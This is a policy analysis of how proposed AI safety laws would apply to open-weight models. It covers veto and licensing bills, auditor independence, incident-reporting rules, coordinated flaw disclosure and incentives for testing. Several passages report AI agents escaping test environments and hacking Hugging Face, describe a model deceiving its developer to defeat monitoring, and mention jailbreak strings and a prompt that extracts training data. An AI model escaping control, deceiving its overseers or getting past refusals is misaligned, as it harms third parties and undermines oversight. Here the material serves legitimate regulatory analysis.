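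As Hashim and colleagues describe the bills, the complaint that developers would need permission to publish applies more exactly to Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act than to the SAFE draft. MONITOR would set up a licensing system, under which a developer may not publish until the government approves, whereas a power to block, like the one in the SAFE draft, lets a developer publish unless the government objects. But the SAFE draft also requires government tests before deployment and sets standards that every covered model must meet. If the tests are unfinished, the developer presumably has to wait, so a slow agency could delay a release as effectively as a licensing office. The critics are therefore largely right about the draft's effect on covered models, even if it never uses the word "licence".

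That objection is not decisive. If a model is dangerous enough to justify a veto, the government has to veto its release before the weights are published. An emergency order can later stop a company from running a model on its own servers, but once the weights are public, it works only against those who host them or run the model as a service.

The liability complaint is harder to judge. Hashim and colleagues write that the SAFE draft would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". That phrase describes an agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company, as OpenAI's models did in July. It fits deliberate misuse less well, because a criminal who tells a model to attack a hospital intends the result.

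Most of the doubt about open models concerns accidents with modified versions. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a published model to manage computer networks, and the new version damages a customer's system. The original developer would say the model was no longer its own, while the customer might say the flaw was already in the published model. Legislators could settle this by making the developer responsible for the files it published and for foreseeable failures in them, and the modifier responsible for any problems its changes introduced. California's SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty in a similar way.

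The sponsors' public case does not address either complaint. Their statement on the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), predates the draft text and never mentions open models. Maloy argued that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release. Jacobs described the emergency authority as a targeted one for serious and immediate danger. Both arguments support testing an open model before publication, but neither justifies holding its developer responsible for changes other people make. Beyer invited further comments on the bill, so open-source groups can still ask for a clear definition.

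The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regulate development by limiting how fast a company's models gain capabilities and requiring a specified level of human oversight. An open developer could meet these conditions while training a model, but it could not meet them on behalf of everyone who later ran a copy.

Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. If open models keep trailing closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, people will be able to download models that hack as well as today's best closed ones about a year before the draft's routine tests would begin.

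### Who has to go to court

To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. According to Stanciuc, the harm would also have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

The word "imminent" is hard to apply to open weights. On the day a model is released, the danger may depend on someone fine-tuning it over the next six months. A judge could reasonably find that no catastrophe was imminent, even though that was the last day an order would have worked. It would be better to ask whether serious harm was likely and whether anyone could still prevent it after publication.

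Speed is also a problem. Evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, but a person can copy all 753 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 in under two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Unless the law also forbids publication while the government considers the report, a developer could make the government's response pointless by uploading the files.

Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked.

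There is still a good argument for involving a judge. An official might block a model because its developer had annoyed the administration, and a small open-source organisation would have few other ways to resist. Hashim attributes the draft partly to Anthropic's own treatment by "a capricious executive branch". But a court can provide this protection before or after the government acts. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill that senators were negotiating in September would let the government block a release, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. This order is safer for open weights because the files stay private while the judge decides. It would be fairer to developers if the block expired after a few weeks unless a court extended it.

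After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part of its draft that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the July FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

### The White House deadline of 31 December

The Trump administration has acted on auditors before Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. As they describe it, the deadline is for hiring an auditor, so a company could presumably meet it without completing an audit. They do not report how "frontier developer" is defined, what the auditors must examine, or any penalty for missing the date.

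It is therefore unclear whether a company that publishes weights has to comply. The August framework exempted open-weight models, and the new requirement might do the same. But the duty applies to developers, and companies such as OpenAI and Meta have both open and closed models. An auditor hired to examine the closed models could easily examine the open ones too, if the contract allowed it. A company that publishes all of its models has more reason to ask the White House whether it is covered.

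The legal force of the deadline is also unclear. Officials described the August framework as voluntary, yet Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies may feel unable to refuse a request from officials who can delay their next release. The White House has less of this influence over an open developer whose model is already public.

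### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic's draft would let a laboratory pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence or required standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

The ban on payment by result prevents only the most direct form of influence. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for ten years. A harsh report doesn't reduce this year's fee, but it may lose the auditor the other $9 million. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay for yearly audits, has the same ban. It also bars an auditor from selling the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, and from auditing the same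 platform for more than ten years in a row.

A stronger remedy is to stop companies choosing their auditors. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire the firms that inspected them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, and measuring smoke is simpler than judging an AI model, but the effect was large.

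Rechecking is particularly easy for open models. An agency can download the same files and repeat a sample of the auditor's tests without telling the auditor or the developer. It could publish the discrepancies and drop auditors who had too many. This would do much more to keep auditors careful in model tests than in process checks, because it is hard to repeat an interview or a search of a company's records.

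Licensing is another way to control quality. The June House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act relied on verifiers licensed by CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A licence can exclude incompetent firms, but strict entry rules also reduce the number of auditors. A small university team might be excellent at testing biological risks but unable to complete the licensing paperwork. Separate licences for model tests and process checks would help, because the two jobs need different skills.

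### Too few auditors

SB 53 relies on what the Carnegie Endowment report on California, which Ziosi co-wrote, calls "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the claims. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" for this to work.

The report's list of contributors shows how small the field is. Since working on the report, one of its 13 writers has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and one of its five advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, and a good auditor may well need experience inside a laboratory. A rule that disqualified everyone with a recent connection to a developer could leave very few people to do audits. Requiring auditors to disclose their connections and wait before auditing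 a former employer seems more practical than a general ban.

The number of auditors a law requires depends mainly on which models it covers. Paskov and colleagues counted 37 families of open-weight models released in the 16 months to April 2026, or about 28 a year. If a full audit took five people three months, auditing those families alone would take about 35 full-time auditors, which is demanding but possible. Auditing every modified version would not be possible, because people add about 71,000 versions of Qwen alone to Hugging Face each year, and spending even one day on each would take more than 300 auditors.

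Tight deadlines make the shortage of auditors worse. If many developers look for auditors in the same month, the richest will hire first, and smaller ones will pay more or wait. A legislator could require audits of the most capable models first and add others as the number of auditors grows, provided the law sets dates for each stage.

### Public testing at no charge

Senators disagreed in September about who should run safety tests. Stan reports that Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Government testing has some clear advantages, since its staff do not depend on the developer for their next contract and can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private firm should have.

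An agency audit is also the best option for a project with no revenue, which could not pay for a private one. Computing for 28 model families a year would cost about $26,000, at the earlier estimate of $920 for a set of runs on a test network, so most of the agency's budget would go on staff. The agency could test small projects for free and bill large companies, which could easily afford the fee.

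A public tester has its own conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department both promotes American technology and oversees its safety, and it might be tempted to treat Chinese models more harshly than American ones. If the agency explains its methods, outsiders can repeat its tests on published models and expose such bias. It can keep the dangerous questions secret and still publish the number of runs, the tools it gave the model and the overall scores. Before release, the agency should give the developer the results and a chance to point out mistakes.

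The SAFE draft's plan to put evaluators inside companies would suit Meta or OpenAI but not a volunteer group that has no office. Sending the files to the agency before publication and answering written questions would be enough for such a group. If the group holds its discussions in public, they already contain most of what a resident evaluator would learn from meetings.

### Shared audits of a base model

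Auditing a base model once for everyone who builds on it can save a great deal of work. The audit would cover whatever later versions inherit, such as the training data, any filtering, the dangerous abilities and the results of worst-case testing. The auditor would publish the results, along with any tests that are safe to release, so that people who modify the model could rerun those tests.

People would need to know that a version came from the audited model. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets anyone confirm that they have the exact files the auditor examined, because changing even one parameter gives a different code. A hash cannot show that a fine-tuned model descends from the audited one, because its files will have different codes. A modifier who used an adapter can publish it separately and name the audited base. Otherwise, an auditor has to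 compare the two sets of weights or rely on the modifier's word.

Sharing the cost could make a thorough audit affordable. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 known descendants. If an audit of such a model cost $500,000, an even split would come to about $3,400 per descendant. But once the results are public, people can use them without paying, so few would contribute voluntarily. A commercial developer should normally pay for the audit of its base model. For a community model, the money could come from a public fund or from the companies that earn the most from using it.

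A shared audit cannot certify later versions, as the difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 showed. Anyone who makes a material change to the model would therefore still need new tests. The base audit should also be dated and expire after a fixed period, because better fine-tuning methods can draw more capability out of the same weights.

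## Reporting incidents and flaws after release

An auditor examines a model at one moment, but people keep learning about it for as long as they use it. There are two main ways to report what they find. In an incident report, a developer tells an authority that its model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. In a flaw report, anyone who finds a defect tells the people who can fix it or warn others, ideally before it hurts anyone. The developer of an open model has no logs from other people's copies, so it mostly depends on outsiders to report problems.

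### What developers must report, and when

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the EU AI Act each require developers of the largest models to report incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports.

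| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Events | Death or injury from unauthorised access to weights or from loss of control; a catastrophe; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Serious cyber breaches; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
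| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
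| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Covered by the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Published totals | Yearly, from January 2027 | Yearly, from January 2028 | None required by the code |
| Largest fine for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

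The two state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

In both states, the fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller laboratory that fails to report would face no fine under these provisions. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI, but has no general exemption for other nonprofits.

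Of the three imaginary projects described earlier, only the company's model is large enough to fall under any of these duties, and only in the EU. A company that builds a high-risk system, such as hiring software, has a separate duty under Article 73 of the AI Act. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the builder must notify the authorities in the country where the incident occurred, within 15 days or, in some urgent cases, two. If the system uses an open model, the builder may learn of a problem long before the model's developer does. Legislators could usefully require the authorities to forward these reports to the developer.

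### Which triggers an open developer can detect

The state laws clearly cover open releases, because they define deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes publishing weights. But the four kinds of incident they list suit closed models much better than open ones.

A developer must report when someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation and a person dies or is injured as a result. Once a developer has published weights under Apache 2.0, everyone is authorised to access and alter them, so unauthorised access or alteration can happen only before release. A licence that forbids harmful uses might make some later modifications unauthorised. A developer who cautiously chose such a licence would then have more to report, which legislators probably didn't intend.

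The developer would certainly hear about a catastrophe that killed more than 50 people, but might not hear that its model was involved. The attacker could have used a renamed version that had been modified several times since the original. Investigators would have to find the model files, identify them and tell the developer.

The laws cover a loss of control that causes death or injury, but they do not say who must have lost control. The developer of a published model does not control other people's copies, so it cannot lose control of them. If the phrase includes a user's loss of control, it covers an agent that escapes a user's control on the user's own computer, and the developer depends on that user to report it. A short addition to the definition, specifying whose loss of control counts, would settle this.

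A developer must report when a model deceives it to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This can happen during training or on the developer's own servers, but not on someone else's machine, where the developer has no controls to defeat.

After publication, an open developer in these states mainly has to report catastrophes and some losses of control, which it will usually learn about from someone else. The EU's list is more useful because it includes smaller events, such as one death or a serious cyber breach, and covers events to which the model contributed only indirectly. However, a developer is even less likely to notice these smaller events without help.

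### Knowing about an incident and looking for one

Suppose someone connects a modified version of a very large open model to agent software. The agent escapes its operator's control and breaks into a hospital's network, and a patient dies. On day 20, a security company publishes an analysis naming the original model as the probable source. The developer's staff read it on day 22, and the police confirm the finding on day 40.

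In New York, the report is due on day 25 if the analysis is enough to support a reasonable belief. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. On that reading, the developer has until day 55. The EU code requires a report even if the developer only suspects a causal link, but the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement. If reading the analysis counts as awareness, the developer must report the cyber breach by day 27 and the death by day 32.

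If the staff never read the analysis, no deadline starts in either state. Large developers in both states must publish and follow a plan that covers identifying incidents, but they write the plan themselves. A duty that depends entirely on actual knowledge therefore gives developers a reason not to look for problems, as it does with risk assessment.

The EU code reduces this incentive by requiring developers to look for incidents. Signatories must review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also help modifiers, users and others to report incidents, and tell them where to do so. An open developer can do this without seeing anyone's prompts. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the European Commission wants providers to collect information in advance because the evidence is scattered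 and easily lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident.

A duty to monitor use directly would be harder to meet, because open-weight developers often lack the practical means, as Chae and colleagues note. A developer could ship software that sent back usage records, but users who chose an open model to keep their records private could delete that software.

Even companies that run their own models find monitoring difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which the US standards agency published in March 2026, draws on workshops with practitioners and a research review. The obstacles it identifies include logs scattered across different systems and weak arrangements for sharing information. With an open model, the logs also belong to different organisations, which may have no contract with the developer.

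Open developers could sensibly be required to maintain a public contact address, read the messages sent to it, check the main incident databases at set intervals and ask hosts to pass on complaints. The law could then treat a developer as knowing whatever these steps would have revealed. For a volunteer project covered by the duty, they might take an hour or two a month.

The code's rule on follow-up reports also needs adjusting for open weights. A developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures and dealt with the remaining systemic risk. The provider of a closed model can switch off the faulty version and close the case. If the developer of an open model publishes a corrected version but thousands of people keep using the old one, an official could reasonably consider the incident unresolved, and the developer would have to keep sending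 updates indefinitely. The rule should let the developer close the case once it has published a correction or warning and notified the hosts.

The final report must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. The developer of an open model may never obtain these, but the code requires information only to the best of its knowledge and lets it record what is missing, so it can still comply. The Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes a form, issued in November 2025, that follows the same list of information.

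### Few public results so far

The largest known incident of the summer of 2026 appears to have fallen outside California's SB 53. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The office of California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether that incident or any other in the past year had to be reported (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*).

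The reason lies in the definitions. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries, or suggested damage near $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception of the developer, which is hard to establish when a model leaves a test environment to get a better score. The public knows about this incident, and dozens of others involving loss of control, because companies disclosed them.

Neither state has published totals. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027, with the information combined and the names removed. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot count them in the meantime. Because few developers have models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the summary may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous. It should at least include how many reports involved models with published weights and how many came from someone other than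 the developer.

In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower the threshold for a catastrophe from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like those that occurred in the summer. The Governor of California's November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also recommended expanding incident reporting but did not specify new triggers. In their Carnegie report on California, Ziosi and colleagues agree that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

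Lower thresholds would produce more evidence, but they would make comparisons between open and closed models less reliable. Suppose an open model and a closed one are each involved in ten reportable incidents, but the closed provider discovers eight and the open developer discovers two. The closed model will look four times as dangerous. An authority should therefore not use the number of reports to decide which kind of release is safer.

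Reports from other people could fill part of this gap. Both state laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the agencies must review only developers' reports and may choose whether to review the rest. For open models, a hospital, a host or a security company will often know more than the developer, so an agency should have to read at least the reports from identified organisations.

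### How coordinated disclosure works

Flaw reports are older than AI, and software developers have a settled way to handle them, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw keeps it private for a time so that the developer can fix it before attackers learn about it. There are usually four steps:

1. *Private notice.* The finder writes to a security contact, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it.
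2. *Confirmation.* The developer acknowledges the report, reproduces the problem and decides how serious it is.
3. *Time to fix.* The two agree on a date for publication, often 90 days after the notice. The deadline gives the developer a reason not to ignore the report.
4. *Publication.* The developer releases the fix and a public warning that lists the affected versions. The finder can then publish the details.

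This process works well for the software that runs AI models. PyTorch, a library that many AI developers use, had a flaw that let a malicious model file take over a computer, even when the user had chosen the setting that was supposed to prevent this. The maintainers released a corrected version in January 2025 and published the warning in April, so users who had updated by then were already safe from the flaw.

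Reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it can also work for a closed model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT would reveal pieces of its training data, including people's contact details, when asked to repeat a single word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. Because OpenAI controlled every copy of the model, it could add a defence for all users at once.

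### What changes when the flaw is in published weights

The first problem is how to report a flaw privately. A flaw in a base model may be present in thousands of modified versions, and most of their makers have no contract with the original developer and may not have left contact details. Telling only the developer leaves these makers unprepared, but telling all of them will soon make the flaw public.

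A flaw in an open-weight model is easier to confirm than one in a closed model, because the finder, the developer and anyone else can test the same files, but it is harder to fix. The developer may have to retrain the model, and the new version may behave differently in ways that break other people's products. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's closed GPT-4o with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

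The old version also remains in use after the deadline. If 1,000 organisations run a flawed model and each month a tenth of those still using it switch to the corrected one, 729 will still have the flaw after three months and 282 after a year. Waiting longer to publish protects more of them, but no delay makes publication completely safe.

The right response depends mainly on whether the person running the model would want the flaw fixed.

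| Flaw | Would the user want a fix? | Sensible handling |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives wrong drug doses, leaks personal data or obeys instructions hidden in a document | Yes | A short private period, then a full public warning through the hosts |
| A certain prompt gets past the model's refusals | Not if the user means harm | Check whether the prompt works on closed models, warn their providers, then publish |
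| A cheap new method gives the model a dangerous ability | Not if the user means harm | Give the method to the developer and a government institute, and publish only a general warning |

Keeping the first kind of flaw secret soon does more harm than good, because users can protect themselves only if they know about it. The clinic could check doses by hand while it waited for a better model.

Keeping quiet about prompts that get past an open model's refusals also achieves little, since an attacker can remove the refusals. But closed models may have the same weakness. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that defeat refusals, many of which also worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google. The providers of closed models can still fix the problem, so they should hear about it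 first.

A method that adds a dangerous ability to a released model is the hardest case. Publishing it would help anyone who already has the weights, but keeping it secret permanently would leave other developers free to release models with the same weakness. A government institute could test those developers' next models for the weakness before release, without publishing the method.

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that even an ordinary fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. It is harder to find a flaw by comparing two sets of weights than two versions of a program, but the release notes may describe the flaw anyway.

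### Standard reports, legal protection and shared distribution

Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed three changes to this process in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The group, which includes specialists in software security, machine learning and law, argues that flaw reporting for AI is far behind that for software.

Their first proposal is a standard report, together with rules of conduct for researchers. A report would identify the affected systems and versions, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and explain who might be harmed. This suits open models well because whoever finds the flaw could include the cryptographic hash of the files, which would show exactly which of several similarly named versions has it.

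They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and to promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. Someone who tests a closed model's refusals may break the provider's terms of service and lose their account, or worry about a lawsuit. A researcher who downloads open weights has no account to lose and usually has permission to alter the model, so this promise matters less. It still matters if the licence restricts use or if the researcher tests a company's hosted copy of the model.

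Developers cannot waive the criminal law, though. In most countries, someone who tests whether an image model can produce sexual images of children commits a crime if the test succeeds. The researchers most able to investigate this misuse therefore have good reason not to. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations carry out such tests. Only legislators can create such an exception, and it should require secure storage and prompt deletion of the images.

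Third, Longpre and colleagues propose a centre that would send each report to everyone it affects. That might mean a few competitors with the same weakness in their products if the model is closed, but for an open model it would include people who modify it, sites that host it and companies that run it for customers. Hosts could first forward the report to uploaders who listed the flawed model as a parent of their own, and post a notice on the model's public page some days later.

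Legal protection for independent evaluators has improved somewhat. Signatories to the EU code of July 2025 promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the findings. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

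The code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk. A developer of open weights could claim this exception for almost any serious flaw, because some old copies will always be in use. The authority should require the developer to explain what it will do with the extra time, because if the developer cannot produce a fix or a better warning, the delay mostly protects its reputation.

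HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for many organisations, published a standard promise of legal protection for good-faith AI research in January 2026, which companies can adopt instead of drafting their own. These promises bind only the organisations that make them, so a researcher may have to deal with a developer, a modifier and a host, each with a different policy. The distribution centre has made less progress. Hugging Face lets people comment on a model's page or report the model to the company, but attackers can see a public comment as soon as users can.

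### The load on volunteer maintainers

A disclosure programme also needs someone to read the reports. Many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers for this, and since 2025 AI has greatly increased the number of reports they receive.

The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From April 2019 the project paid bounties to people who found security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was receiving about two security reports a week and that around a fifth appeared to be "AI slop", plausible but worthless text from a language model. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for between half an hour and three hours. Some of those volunteers had only about three hours a week for curl.

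Only about one report in 20 described a real vulnerability in 2025, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. If three or four people each spend an hour on a report, the team's time per real vulnerability rose from about 23 hours to 70. AI cannot fully explain the decline, because far more reports were wrong than looked machine-written. Some people may have used AI and hidden it well, and others may have been hoping for a reward.

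AI can also produce excellent reports. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl team a long list of possible problems he had found using AI-based tools, which led to about 50 fixes. Rogers understood the results and checked them before sending the list, which most of the other reporters evidently had not done.

By the spring of 2026, the problem had changed from false reports to too many true ones. Stenberg wrote that the slop had become a "plain security report tsunami", with many good reports, and that he was spending hours on them every day. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, recalled that the team received two or three a week about two years earlier. By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to recruit more maintainers to handle them.

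Bulk searches by AI companies add to this. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.AI disclosed an average of about nine vulnerabilities per affected project. If each took as long to check as a report to curl, an average project would need about 32 hours to check them all, before fixing anything. Projects had two weeks before the weights came out.

### Which intake rules helped

In May 2025 the curl project began asking people whether they had used AI to find a problem or write the report, and said it would ban those who sent slop. But the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities stayed very low for the rest of the year. A ban does little to deter someone who can open another account, and maintainers can't tell from an honest answer about AI use whether a report is correct.

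The project then stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg explained that the aim was to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched claims. The programme had been worthwhile, having paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Within a few months of the change, the slop had largely disappeared, and the number of good reports had not fallen as a result. Ending the rewards probably helped reduce the slop, but AI tools were improving at the same time, and no similar project had kept its rewards to allow a comparison.

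When curl ended the rewards, it also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but moved them back a month later because GitHub's tools did not suit the work. A small project that sets up a reporting channel needs a private place to discuss each report, a way to close bad ones quickly and a record of who sent them.

In early 2026, Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, began requiring people who report flaws to have a minimum reputation score on HackerOne. Such a rule can keep out people who have sent many bad reports, but it also excludes newcomers who have found a real flaw. A project that adopts it should offer another way to get in touch.

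Requiring proof seems the most promising rule because it helps with good reports as well as bad ones. In early 2026 Anthropic used one of its models to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla said the reports included minimal test cases, so its engineers could reproduce each problem quickly and began fixing some within hours. Mozilla has paid security staff, but a volunteer would benefit even more from running a short test instead of studying a long explanation. For a flaw in a model, the equivalent of a test case would be the file hash, the exact prompt and settings, and the number of failures in a stated number of attempts.

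Companies that search for flaws in bulk could reasonably have stricter obligations, because they have staff and computing power that volunteer maintainers lack. They can check each finding themselves, combine duplicates, suggest a fix and ask maintainers how many reports the project can handle each week.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to help open-source projects with security, including the growing number of AI-generated reports. Anthropic promised another $4 million to open-source security organisations in April. At $150,000 a year for each person, the March money would pay for about 83 person-years of work, enough to check more than 40,000 reports at curl's rate, but far fewer if the same people also write the fixes. A shared team of paid specialists would help small projects more than separate grants,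 because volunteers who have no time to read reports probably have no time to apply for grants.

Legislators should therefore start a reporting deadline when a maintainer confirms the flaw or has strong evidence of an attack. If receiving a flaw report were enough to start it, a volunteer project could face a 72-hour deadline for every false claim in its inbox. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour warning, for example, applies only to vulnerabilities that someone is already exploiting. For other reports, a volunteer project should only have to publish a contact address and say honestly how long an answer may take. If nobody can answer, the project should say so, and the finder can then take the report to the host or a public agency.

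## Rewarding developers who test and disclose

Most reporting duties cover only what a developer already knows, so a developer that fears a bad result can lawfully avoid reporting it by not running the test. This is a particular problem for California's SB 53, which Ziosi and colleagues say is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies. Legislators can require tests, but they can also reduce the burden on developers of running them and disclosing the results. Economists were studying this choice long before AI laws existed.

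### When a developer will admit a violation

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts from a standard model in which an authority catches some offenders by chance and fines them. It then lets offenders report themselves in return for a smaller, certain penalty.

Suppose a developer has published a model without a required assessment. The authority catches 20% of developers who keep quiet and fines them $1 million, so silence costs on average

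0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000.

Reporting takes $30,000 of staff time and legal advice. The developer therefore reports only if the reduced fine is below $170,000.

A fine just below that level hardly weakens deterrence, because a developer that breaks the rule still loses almost $200,000 whether it confesses or not. Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from self-reporting. The authority doesn't have to find the people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. Certainty matters most to a small company that a $1 million fine would bankrupt. It might report even if the reduced fine were somewhat above $170,000.

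Full immunity, unlike a reduced fine, can make it profitable to break the rule. Suppose a developer could save $100,000 by skipping the assessment. If the fine is reduced to $169,000, skipping the assessment and then confessing costs $199,000, so the developer does better to obey. Removing the fine lowers that cost to $30,000, which leaves the developer $70,000 better off for breaking the rule.

As Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) point out in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, the model assumes that offenders know about all their violations without having to investigate. That assumption is reasonable for a missed deadline, but it is an important limitation for AI, because a developer may have no idea that its AI model can help someone make a weapon until it pays for a test.

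### Why a disclosure duty can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed this case. In their model, each firm sells a different product and does not know how much harm that product will cause. A firm can pay to test its product, at a cost that varies from firm to firm, and can prove the result to buyers. Buyers know the spread of risks across all products, but cannot tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested.

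Firms test less when disclosure is mandatory than when it is voluntary. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers are somewhat suspicious of silent firms, but many of those firms haven't tested, so a firm with a bad result can hide among them. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm has to publish bad results too, which makes testing less attractive. Firms also lose less by not testing, because buyers no longer suspect silent firms of hiding bad results.

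Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure lets buyers learn of every danger that firms know about, but firms test more when disclosure is voluntary, which reveals more products that are safer than buyers thought. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

They also show why firms may test too little even without fear of punishment. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm under mandatory disclosure gains only half of what society gains from its test, which is an argument for a subsidy. For example, if a test costs $50,000 and is worth $80,000 to society, it would be worth only $40,000 to the firm, so the firm would not run it.

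Suppose a test of an AI model costs $50,000 and finds a flaw 30% of the time. Disclosing the flaw then costs the developer $400,000 in fines, delay and lost business. The expected cost of testing is

$50,000 + 0.3 × $400,000 = $170,000.

Not testing costs nothing if the law requires developers to disclose only the flaws they know about. If the cost of disclosure fell to $40,000, the total would be

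$50,000 + 0.3 × $40,000 = $62,000.

A $70,000 grant would then cover the cost, with $8,000 left over. Without the cheaper disclosure, the grant would have to be more than $170,000.

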